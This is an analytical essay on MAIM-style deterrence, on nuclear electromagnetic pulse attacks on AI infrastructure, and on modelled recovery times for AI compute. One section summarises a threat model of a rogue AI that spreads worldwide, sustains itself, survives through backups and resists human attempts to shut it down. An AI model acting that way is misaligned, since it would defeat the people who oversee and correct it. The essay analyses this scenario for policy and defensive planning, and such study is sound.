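Hendrycks and his co-authors also think AI projects are easy to sabotage. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying it would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. If every government knows that its rivals can sabotage an attempt at dominance, it may decide not to make one. The idea of striking first has precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the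 early 1960s.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions on a ladder, from mild to severe:

1. Espionage against AI developers.
2. Covert sabotage, such as hacking that quietly spoils a training run or makes chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Broader hostilities, including large-scale attacks on many data centres and threats to things unrelated to AI.

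A nuclear pulse is not on this ladder, although "exotic EMP devices" appear elsewhere in the paper as an example of weapons that advanced AI might make possible. A pulse's effects would put it on the top rung, but it would defeat two precautions the paper recommends. One is to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on them spares the population. The other is to leave alone data centres that only run everyday AI services. A pulse would hit the cities and the everyday services along with the training run.

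Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists an electromagnetic pulse last among six kinds of sabotage, after cyberattacks, unattributed damage to data centres, assassinations of researchers, conventional missiles and tactical nuclear strikes. Delaney thinks the likelihood that China would use each one falls greatly from the top of the list to the bottom.

Delaney also puts rough probabilities on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur:

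- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence first (70 per cent).
- If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. This figure is one researcher's judgement and covers every kind of sabotage. Delaney does not estimate the chance of a pulse, which would be a small part of the total.

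The pulse matters more in Delaney's argument as a way to overcome American defences. If the United States moved its AI underground or spread a training run over many sites, other attacks might fail. Delaney argues that a few nuclear explosions could still do very widespread damage, and that the United States probably could not intercept every weapon. The claim about interception is sound for an attack by China, but the claim about damage is much less certain because the evidence on AI hardware suggests that many accelerators would crash rather than burn out.

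### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Some critics doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a rival might steal the AI or stay close behind, and would probably keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at a wide variety of tasks. It argues that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, which might sometimes be unworkable.

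Even a government that believed in the danger might not see it coming. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that cost considerably less than its American competitors. A country might miss an advance of this kind and act too late, or see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack for no reason. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side strikes early because it expects the other to do so. Hacking a rival over a false alarm would be embarrassing and costly, but the harm from a nuclear explosion could be irreparable.

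Wildeford and Delaney add that AI improves gradually, so a rival has no obvious moment to act. They also doubt that the threat is credible, because the victim might retaliate. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a third objection. A country that stops its AI project because of a threat loses roughly as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it has little to lose by carrying on.

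Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics have taken the comparison with nuclear deterrence too literally. MAIM relies on disabling a project before it succeeds, rather than on threatening to retaliate after an attack, so it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They propose the start of an intelligence recursion as a red line, and say most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. Less precise lines can work too. Nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never defined exactly what would provoke a response.

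They also argue that false alarms are a danger of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. The country with little to lose would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research. Milder sabotage would also give it several warnings before anything worse happened.

This reply is fairly convincing for hacking but much less so for a pulse. A government can begin with a small cyberattack, deny it and see what happens, but it cannot do that with a nuclear missile. Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as a proportionate response to a bid for total power, but a blackout across several states would be hard to call proportionate. They also say that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", but they mean retaliation by the saboteur, whereas Wildeford and Delaney were worried about retaliation by the victim. Their main answer to that worry is that norms will change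 as governments understand the stakes, making sabotage easier to justify. Norms on hacking might well change in this way, but the norm against using nuclear weapons has lasted since 1945 and seems much less likely to.

### An AI beyond human control

Vermeer considers an AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the American government. The AI might be able to keep itself running without human help. Vermeer looks for responses that the United States could carry out alone, quickly and with global effect, and identifies a pulse as one of the few that qualify. Vermeer focuses on using E1 to damage electronics and treats blackouts from E3 mainly as collateral damage.

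A pulse would be a viable option only if four assumptions held:

1. The pulse damages or disrupts enough of the electronics that the AI needs.
2. The United States has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them.
3. The attack harms the AI more than it harms people's efforts to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers do not respond with a massive nuclear attack.

Nobody can test how much equipment would fail except by setting off a real pulse. Vermeer notes that large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings, and that an attack might still work by cutting off their electricity, even if the chips survived.

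The number of weapons needed depends on how strong a field the attacker wants. Vermeer estimates that a single explosion produces more than 75 per cent of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, so exposing all of it to a field that strong would take about 80 explosions, which is within Vermeer's own range of 50 to 100. Exposing a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150.

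The number of explosions needed would be far lower if a weaker field were enough, or if the aim were to black out the grid rather than break the electronics. Targeting only known data centres would also reduce it. The United States has more than 1,500 deployed warheads, so the number of warheads is not the main obstacle, although Vermeer also assumes that their designs would be suitable. Each explosion disturbs the atmosphere, which would have to recover before the next one. Nobody knows how long that would take, and the delay could give the AI time to react.

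The third assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. A large share of the world's AI chips are in the United States, so an American president fighting a global AI would have to detonate nuclear weapons above American territory. The attack could cripple the electricity, communications and computers that people would need to keep fighting. Vermeer warns that the AI might recover from backups or act through shielded robots. A pulse does not reliably erase stored data, so even if the attack stopped every running copy of the AI, a copy on an unplugged drive would probably survive.

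The attack would also cripple other countries' infrastructure. Vermeer writes that, without communication and a credible signal of intent, it would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike and invite a response in kind, perhaps even from partners. The United States could try to get other nuclear powers to agree first, but negotiations would remove most of the advantage of a pulse, which is that one country can act alone and fast. An AI that had broken into government networks might also find out about the plan.

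Vermeer concludes that the four assumptions may be extremely unlikely to all hold, especially for a global attack, and that a pulse may not be a viable option. If the authorities know where the AI is running, they would do better to cut the power to that data centre or region.

The other options in the paper have serious problems too. Shutting down the internet might contain the AI but would not destroy it, and a capable AI could find other routes. Specialised AI programs might hunt it down or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work, but they are speculative and could get out of control. The paper puts more weight on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. Participants in a RAND exercise about an attack by rogue AI agents also stressed preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the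 participants wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan.

### A limited step or a nuclear first strike?

An attacker might present a pulse attack as limited and nearly bloodless, because it would cause no blast or fire on the ground and the pulse itself does not injure people. The victim's leaders would have to decide whether to kill perhaps millions of people in response to an attack that had directly killed almost nobody. If they hesitated, the attacker might escape retaliation.

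This argument has some force, because a threat to retaliate is less credible when retaliation seems out of proportion. But a long blackout kills people. Hurricane Maria and its aftermath caused excess deaths equal to about 0.1 per cent of Puerto Rico's population. If a blackout affected 50 million people and the death rate were a tenth as high, about 5,000 people would die, more than in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The victim's government might also base its response on much higher forecasts, including the unsupported claim that 90 per cent of Americans would die.

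The victim would also have to make its first decisions before the explosion, probably without knowing whether the warhead would explode in space or over a city. Delaney notes that if China fired a non-nuclear long-range missile at the United States, Americans apparently could not be sure it was non-nuclear. Even a conventional strike on a data centre might therefore look like a nuclear attack, and a pulse attack would use an actual nuclear weapon.

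Military planners have long expected a pulse to open a larger nuclear attack, because it could disrupt communications before the other warheads arrived. A country hit by one would have good reason to fear that more warheads were coming. It could probably still retaliate, since the nuclear powers protect their command systems against the pulse and several of them keep missiles on submarines. The attack would harm civilians more than the forces that could retaliate.

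The victim's response would also depend on the number of explosions. One might pass for a warning, especially if little on the ground failed, and the victim might choose a conventional response. Nobody would mistake 50 for a limited step. An attacker might be unable to stop a large AI programme without appearing to start an all-out war.

### Law, satellites and neutral countries

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in space and under water. That would clearly rule out a peacetime demonstration by the United States or Russia, both members. It is a weaker barrier in war. When the US Senate was considering the treaty, the American government held that it did not restrict using nuclear weapons in armed conflict. China and North Korea never joined, and members can leave with three months' notice.

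The general law of war is a bigger obstacle. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. A pulse that reaches a data centre also reaches the hospital next to it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally break these rules, but it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

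A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would probably say that its survival was at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja make part of this argument when they suggest that states could regard the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. But the United Nations Charter allows self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but extending that to a technology whose effects nobody can predict would be a large step.

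Other countries would suffer even if they had no part in the dispute. Starfish Prime exposed everything within about 2,200 kilometres of the point below it, an area of some 15 million square kilometres, or about one and a half times the size of China. An explosion that exposed most of a large country would almost certainly reach its neighbours too, although the field would be much weaker towards the edge. China's neighbours include Russia, India and North Korea, all of which have nuclear weapons.

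A nuclear explosion in space can damage any country's satellites. The American nuclear test Starfish Prime damaged Ariel 1, the first satellite of Britain, a US ally. More than 10,000 working satellites are now in orbit. The number lost would depend on where and how the weapon exploded, and the attacker might lose many of its own. If satellites that warn of missile launches failed, governments already alarmed by the explosion would become more nervous.

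### What Russia, China and North Korea have said

Claims about foreign plans to use a pulse come largely from Americans who campaigned for protection against it. The most prominent was Peter Pry, who had also worked for the EMP Commission. Pry collected Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian military writings and argued that all four countries regarded the pulse as part of cyber and electronic warfare, and so might consider it less serious than other nuclear attacks. The writings show that officers have thought about the pulse, but not that their countries plan to use it. Some describe what the United States might do, or how to defend against a pulse.

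North Korea has made the clearest official statement. In September 2017, its state news agency announced a hydrogen bomb that could explode at high altitude for a powerful pulse attack. The announcement is good evidence that the government wants others to fear such an attack, but not that the weapon would work as described. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had around 50 warheads, so even the low end of Vermeer's range for the contiguous United States would use all of them.

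The best-known Russian threat of such an attack comes from the recollections of American politicians. In 1999, during the war over Kosovo, members of Congress met Russian counterparts in Vienna. Roscoe Bartlett, the congressman who later asked about the 90 per cent figure, recalled that Vladimir Lukin, a senior Russian parliamentarian, had said Russia could shut down the American grid with a single high-altitude explosion. Lukin made the remark in an angry meeting and was not stating Russian policy, and Bartlett was an advocate of protecting the grid.

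Published Russian doctrine is more useful for predicting how Russia would respond to a pulse. Under that doctrine, reliable information about a ballistic missile attack on Russia or its allies could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. Russia could therefore retaliate before it knew that the warheads were meant only to produce a pulse.

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Pry suggested in a 2020 report on China that its military might not count a pulse as breaking that promise. China has published no such exception, though outsiders cannot be sure that it would keep the promise in a desperate war.

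None of these statements concerns AI. Delaney suggests that Russia may have a stronger reason than China to sabotage a rival's AI, because it has less hope of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models. These arguments about motive do not show that Russia has such a plan, and a country with a strong motive would still have to fear retaliation.

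### Hackers, missiles and the debate of 2026

A government that wanted to slow down a rival's AI would have several less dangerous options. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways for hackers to corrupt a model, poison its training data or interfere with cooling and power. Training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so the victim might take sabotage for an ordinary fault.

Hacking has limits, however. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?*, which models attacks on each country's computing, argues that cyberattacks on important infrastructure tend to work only once, because each attack reveals a weakness that defenders can repair. After a few serious incidents, AI companies might disconnect their most sensitive training sites from the internet and screen their staff more carefully.

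The attacks of 2026 showed that conventional strikes can do damage that software repairs will not fix. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that hitting the cooling or power equipment can be enough, without flattening the building. But *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* estimates that slowing a superpower by several years would require hitting dozens of sites, including chip factories. It considers such an attack enormously difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China, which has less ability to project force overseas and would face more targets.

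| Method | Reach | Can the attacker deny it? | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Chosen projects | Often | Defenders learn and repair |
| Conventional strikes | Chosen sites | Rarely | Dozens of targets, risk of war |
| Nuclear pulse | A region or more | Rarely | Uncertain damage, civilian harm, risk of nuclear war |

The pulse's one military advantage over the other methods is that it can reach many sites at once, including some the attacker has not found. This would matter more if companies spread their training over many small data centres. The attack would still leave foreign chip factories untouched unless the attacker struck those too, and it would give the victim's allies a strong reason to help it rebuild.

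Rivals may be less likely to use extreme methods of attack if milder ones remain available. Delaney suggests that anyone who favours MAIM might not want AI companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals who cannot hack a project may turn to missiles. This advice is uncomfortable for the companies, since weak security also helps thieves and terrorists. MAIM also discourages heavy fortification of AI sites, because a rival could see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Ordinary surge protection and spare parts are unlikely to give that impression, but enclosing a large AI campus in a steel shield might.

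In August 2026, strikes on Chinese data centres became a subject of public debate in Washington. CNAS recommended that the US government run an exercise on how it might block a Chinese AGI project, and at what point. It also advised preparing to copy or steal the technology if China built AGI first. Jacob Stokes, the former White House official who wrote the recommendations, argued that the government should consider military strikes on the data centres involved, possibly before China had succeeded. Agencies would have to work out which facilities to hit, with what weapons, and how likely the strikes were to lead to a general war.

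William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a campaign group in Washington, called it the height of recklessness to attack data centres because of what China might do with them in future. He warned that this could start a war between two nuclear powers. Stokes was proposing only that the government study the option, not recommending an attack. Hartung's objection applies even more strongly to a pulse, because the attack would begin with a nuclear explosion.

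Several RAND researchers want to reduce the fear that makes sabotage tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) argues that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. Both approaches need some trust between Washington and Beijing. In May 2026 the US and Chinese leaders discussed AI and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

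## How far would such an attack set back AI development?

The delay could range from a few weeks to several years. It would depend more on how long the power stayed off and how long the supply of new chips was interrupted than on how many chips burnt out.

The only published estimate specific to an electromagnetic pulse appears to be Delaney's, that a small number of explosions could set AI back by "years". No calculation supports it, and it assumes severe damage to AI data centres, which is doubtful. Vermeer's range of 50 to 100 is an estimate of how many explosions it would take to expose the United States to a strong field, not of how long AI would take to recover.

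*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists several ways in which war in general could delay AI by many years. A war could destroy data centres, power plants or chip factories, divert chips to the military, or kill, conscript or displace AI experts. The forecast predates most of the current building boom, but its list is still useful because a pulse could cause several of these effects at once.

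### A model of attacks on computing

The most relevant numbers come from the 2026 model of attacks on American and Chinese computing that also put the number of sites an attacker would have to hit in the dozens. The modeller roughly estimates that such attacks would delay AI development by one to five years, but the model covers the physical destruction of chips and chip factories, not a pulse.

The calculation starts with a target, the "effective compute" needed to train an AI of a certain ability, such as a superintelligence. Effective compute combines the number and speed of the chips with the quality of the software. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

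The modeller takes the world's total compute in each future month from a forecast of chip supply, then uses data on known clusters of AI chips to divide it between countries and sites. The modeller assumes that China's share will fall from about 14 per cent to 9 per cent by the date of the attack, as imports, smuggling and the rental of foreign chips become harder. In a separate model of software progress, a country with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and so improves its algorithms more slowly. The modeller then removes some of the compute, runs the calculation again and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

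| Attack | What the country loses | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, on data centres | 50–90% of its existing compute | Very short delay |
| Minimal, on supply | Advanced chip factories and packaging plants | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but little effect late in the race |
| Medium | Both | Similar peak delay, but the attack stays effective for longer |
| Maximal | Both, plus 90% of new compute every month | Much longer delay |

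Losing existing chips matters little because each year's new chips add more compute than all earlier years combined. Losing the factories matters more because most of the compute a country will ever use does not exist yet. The factories matter less as AI advances, because by the time AI looks powerful enough to alarm a rival government, the chips needed for the last step to superintelligence may already be running. In every scenario, an attack in the final year before superintelligence caused a delay of three years or less.

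These results assume that the damaged country keeps racing and pays whatever it costs to stay on schedule. The modeller acknowledges that private investors and insurers would probably become unwilling to fund or insure billion-dollar buildings that might be bombed, so the government would have to step in. The model also covers only attacks on compute. A pulse would do much of its harm through the grid, so the range of one to five years is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the delay a pulse would cause.

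### Pooling the chips that survive

A government can shorten the delay by taking over the surviving chips and giving them to one project. In the model, the leading company gets nine-tenths of them, stops serving customers and devotes all its computing power to research. This nearly eliminates the delay from the medium attack. If the attack hit only the chip supply, the leading company could end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

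Recent figures make this plausible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, measures compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. About 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to its *AI chips*, which would make the American share about 11.5 million.

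If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of that, 1.15 million would remain, and a project that received nine-tenths of the remainder would have just over a million. OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers, had about 1.74 million at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but used about half of its compute, some 870,000, for research and training. A pooled American project could therefore have had more compute for research after an attack that destroyed nine chips in ten than OpenAI had before the attack.

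The pooled chips would be less useful than their number suggests. They would be of several makes and spread across many buildings, with connections poorly suited to a single large training run. After a pulse, many would also have no electricity, and damaged communications would make them harder to coordinate. Ownership is less of a problem, since five companies held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

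Pooling also helps less if a country has already done it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will centralise its compute so that at least one laboratory can nearly match its American rivals. In the United States, compute may become concentrated without government action. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than everyone else, which gives them about 80 per cent within five years. A government would then have little other compute to hand over to them.

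### Recovering from the loss of 90 per cent of chips

A simple calculation shows how fast growth makes up for lost chips. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, the stock doubles every *T* months, and an attack destroys 90 units. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the stock after *t* months is what it would have been anyway, minus 90:

stock = 100 × 2^(*t*/*T*) − 90

The latest measured doubling time, for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, is nine months. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), reports that this computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock will grow at the same rate as sales if the trend continues for long enough, and the two rates already seem close. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold a year, which means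 doubling in just under nine months.

With a doubling time of nine months, the country is back to 100 units after 8.3 months. After one year it has 162 units instead of 252, and after two years it has 545 instead of 635. The country never makes up the missing 90 units, but they are a shrinking share of the total.

The lag is the difference between today's date and the date on which the original trend would have reached today's stock:

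lag = *t* − *T* × log₂(2^(*t*/*T*) − 0.9)

On the day of the attack, the lag is 30 months, because the attack leaves the country with the stock it had 30 months earlier. The table shows how quickly the lag shrinks and how faster or slower growth would change it.

| Doubling time | Old stock regained after | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.5 months | 3.2 months | 0.9 months |
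| 9 months | 8.3 months | 5.7 months | 2.0 months |
| 12 months | 11.1 months | 10.3 months | 4.4 months |

The seven-month doubling time is an earlier estimate for the total stock, which Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* from growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The 12-month row allows for a slowdown. Epoch AI found that sales growth had fallen from about sixfold in 2023, and saw some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though these were not statistically significant.

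New chips also need data centres to house them. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) puts the construction time for the shell of a very large data centre at 18 to 24 months, and the total at four to six years where developers have to wait for a grid connection. The calculation therefore works only if the buildings meant for next year's chips are already under construction and escape damage in the attack. A pulse does less harm than bombing in this respect, because it leaves the buildings standing.

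### When chip production or power stops

If an attack destroyed no AI chips but stopped chip production for a year, and the factories then restarted at their old output and growth rate, the country would remain 12 months behind its original trend permanently. In the long run, this would be far worse than losing 90 per cent of its chips while production continued, which would leave it only two months behind after two years.

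If both happen, the country needs about 20 months to regain its old stock and is still nearly 18 months behind after two years. But if the factories keep working and only deliveries stop, the chips pile up in warehouses and the country catches up once it can install them.

To stop chip production, an attack would have to hit the places where chips are made, and very little production happens where most of the chips end up. Taiwan makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The Global Microchip Conflict*. Japan supplies about 90 per cent of silicon wafers, Europe controls the crucial machines that print circuits on them, and the United States leads in design software. Taiwan is also central to packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. TechSpot describes an AI chip made in Arizona that had to be sent to Taiwan to be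 finished.

The essayist Gwern called the chip industry dangerously centralised long before the present boom. Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* compares chip factories to the knot of a bow tie, with many suppliers on one side, many users on the other, and a few plants in between. Gwern expects this concentration to last because a factory costs so much that only enormous output can pay for it. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, expects a factory due in 2028 to cost more than $32 billion.

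A pulse over the United States would not damage Taiwan's chip factories, but a long blackout in Taiwan, whatever caused it, would affect nearly every country that buys AI chips. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and companies considered how to respond if China's attempt to take Taiwan cut off the supply of chips. They found that there were generally no good short-term options.

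Loss of power is different because the chips survive and can be used again. If all of a country's data centres lost power for three months while new chips continued to arrive, its stock of chips would be a quarter larger when the power returned, and the data centres could make up the missed work in about 2.4 months. After a six-month outage, they would need about 4.1 months.

These figures assume that researchers can catch up by using more chips at once. But some experiments have to be run in order because each result determines what to try next, so a team that has been idle for six months may finish close to six months late. The length of the outage is therefore a sensible upper estimate of the delay, provided nothing else holds up the restart.

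### When everything fails together

A pulse may leave most of the chips intact but damage the systems they depend on at many sites at once, which would probably hold up AI development. Conventional strikes on data centres, by contrast, leave the rest of the country able to help with repairs.

A data centre cannot restart until it has power, cooling, a network, spare parts and staff. Suppose each of the five has an 80 per cent chance of being available within three months. If the chances are independent, the site has only a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of having all five by then. But the same blackout may delay all of them, so they are more likely to be either all available or all missing. This raises the figure for one site towards 80 per cent, but it also means that sites tend to face shortages at the same time and cannot borrow parts or engineers from one another.

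Parts would be scarce because factories that make pumps, controllers and power supplies might also have lost power. Hospitals, water companies and telephone networks would need many of the same parts. New data centres would also compete with the grid for large power transformers, which already take more than two years to arrive.

Staff are harder to replace than pumps. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* says that much of the world's AI expertise is in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and argues that losing thousands of these experts could plausibly delay AI development by years. A pulse does not injure people directly, so such a loss would require evacuation, conscription or a wider war. In a shorter blackout, most of the experts would survive but might be unable to travel or communicate, and many would put their families before their work.

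Rebuilding might run short of money before it ran short of engineers. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies in that position have to draw on reserves, borrow or raise money from shareholders to keep building. A nuclear explosion over their main market would frighten lenders and shareholders, and customers without electricity would stop paying for AI services. A year-long halt in investment could do more lasting harm than losing many accelerators, for the same reason that a year without chip production does.

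A government at war might make up the shortfall by treating AI as vital, paying for repairs and giving data centres the first available generators. Or it might worsen the shortfall by diverting chips, engineers and diesel to the armed forces and to keeping people alive.

### Three illustrative cases

The cases below apply the arithmetic to a pulse over the United States. Their inputs are invented, so they are not forecasts. They assume that American compute doubles every nine months and leave out any wider war.

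| Assumption | Brief upset | Regional blackout | National collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of American AI compute that stops | All | Half | All |
| Time until it restarts | 2 weeks | 6 months | 2 years |
| Chips lost for good | 1% | 10% of those in the region | 30% |
| New chips and construction | Continue | Continue | Stop for 2 years, then resume at the old pace |
| **Delay to American AI** | **Under 3 weeks** | **About 3–7 months** | **2 years or more** |

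In the brief-upset case, nearly all the delay comes from restarting. Losing 1 per cent of the chips adds about four days. This case is possible only if the backup power and cooling controls mostly work, or if staff can fix them quickly.

The regional blackout leaves the other half of the country's compute running. The lower figure assumes that everyone can move their work freely, so the only losses are half the country's compute for six months and a few damaged chips. The upper figure is for a company that has all its people and machines inside the region and cannot move. Pooling could bring the delay below three months, since the government could restore the leading project's compute by taking it from other users.

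This case assumes a longer outage than a single explosion is likely to cause, based on the evidence on the grid. If most places had power again within days or weeks, the delay would be closer to that from a brief upset. Six months would be more realistic for a site that had lost a large transformer or was waiting for replacement cooling controllers.

In the national collapse scenario, the country is about 29 months behind the original trend when it restarts. A year later the gap has shrunk to about 26 months, as new chips make up for the damaged ones. The two years without growth account for nearly all of that gap, so the result would hardly change if every accelerator survived.

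The assumption that growth would resume at the old pace is optimistic, because a country that had been without electricity for a year or more would have more urgent uses for its money. If compute then doubled every 18 months instead of every nine, American AI would fall another six months behind the original trend each year. The delay in this scenario has no obvious upper limit, but the scenario requires far more damage to the grid than most published simulations predict.

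### What would survive

Even a national collapse would not force AI development to start over. The most valuable product of a training run is the model's parameters, or weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, far less than a training checkpoint. A company with a copy abroad can lose every data centre at home and still have its best model. Copies of "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, are already spread around the world.

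Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a damaged country could use good AI, including for research and repairs, long before it could train better models. The weights, a small group of accelerators and a generator would be enough to run a copy.

Published methods would survive in papers, software and the memories of researchers abroad. Unpublished methods are more vulnerable, because they may exist only on a company's computers and in the heads of its staff. A rival that had a model's weights would not necessarily know how to train its successor.

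Better algorithms would continue to reduce the number of chips needed for training. A reader's comment on Delaney's essay puts the improvement at about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $4 million in five years. Progress would probably slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, but research outside the blackout area would continue. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that more efficient algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites will eventually allow developers to go beyond the present frontier without big data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development, also questions in *Refining MAIM* whether sabotage can deny a country progress.

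### One country's lead and the world's progress

A delay of several months could end the United States' lead without making much difference to when the world gets more powerful AI, because other developers are close behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. This gap is only a rough guide to how far other countries are behind, because some open-weight models are American.

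Suppose the best developers elsewhere are also four months behind. If American AI development stopped completely and they kept up their pace, they would reach the level where it stopped in four months. From then on, the world's best AI would be four months behind where it would have been. The worldwide delay is therefore the shorter of the American delay and this four-month gap. In the brief upset, the world loses under three weeks and the United States keeps its lead. In the regional blackout, the world loses about four months at most, and the United States may lose its lead. In the national collapse, the United States loses more than two years, but the world might lose only a few months.

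That last figure is too optimistic, since the followers could hardly keep up their pace if the American economy had collapsed. Some of them learn from American models and research, and they have much less compute. If all American AI compute stopped working, about 28 per cent of the world's stock would remain. If the chip factories kept running and buyers elsewhere took every chip that American companies would have bought, the world's stock would be 4.4 months behind the original trend after a year and 1.6 months behind after two. But the American companies own most of the world's AI compute and are the factories' best customers, and it is hard to see who else would spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year during a global crisis.

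China would probably take the lead in AI models, but it would have trouble extending that lead. About 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, including chips that it makes itself. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total at the end of 2025. China might find foreign chips easier to buy if American export controls collapsed along with the American economy, but it could not quickly make enough of its own.

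Still, a shortage of chips does not weaken AI in proportion. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, a lead of about 26 months if the stock doubles every nine months. Yet the best open-weight models are only about four months behind, and Epoch AI describes those of China's DeepSeek as not too far behind in quality. Chinese developers may be concentrating their chips better, copying more, or using cleverer methods, and American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. The lags calculated above for chips may therefore greatly overstate the delay to AI itself, at least while there is a leader to follow.

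Unlike an American blackout, a long halt in chip production would slow every country that relies on advanced chips, even if no data centre lost power, and might leave their ranking in AI development unchanged. The United States would start with by far the largest stock of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to disruptions in semiconductor supply.
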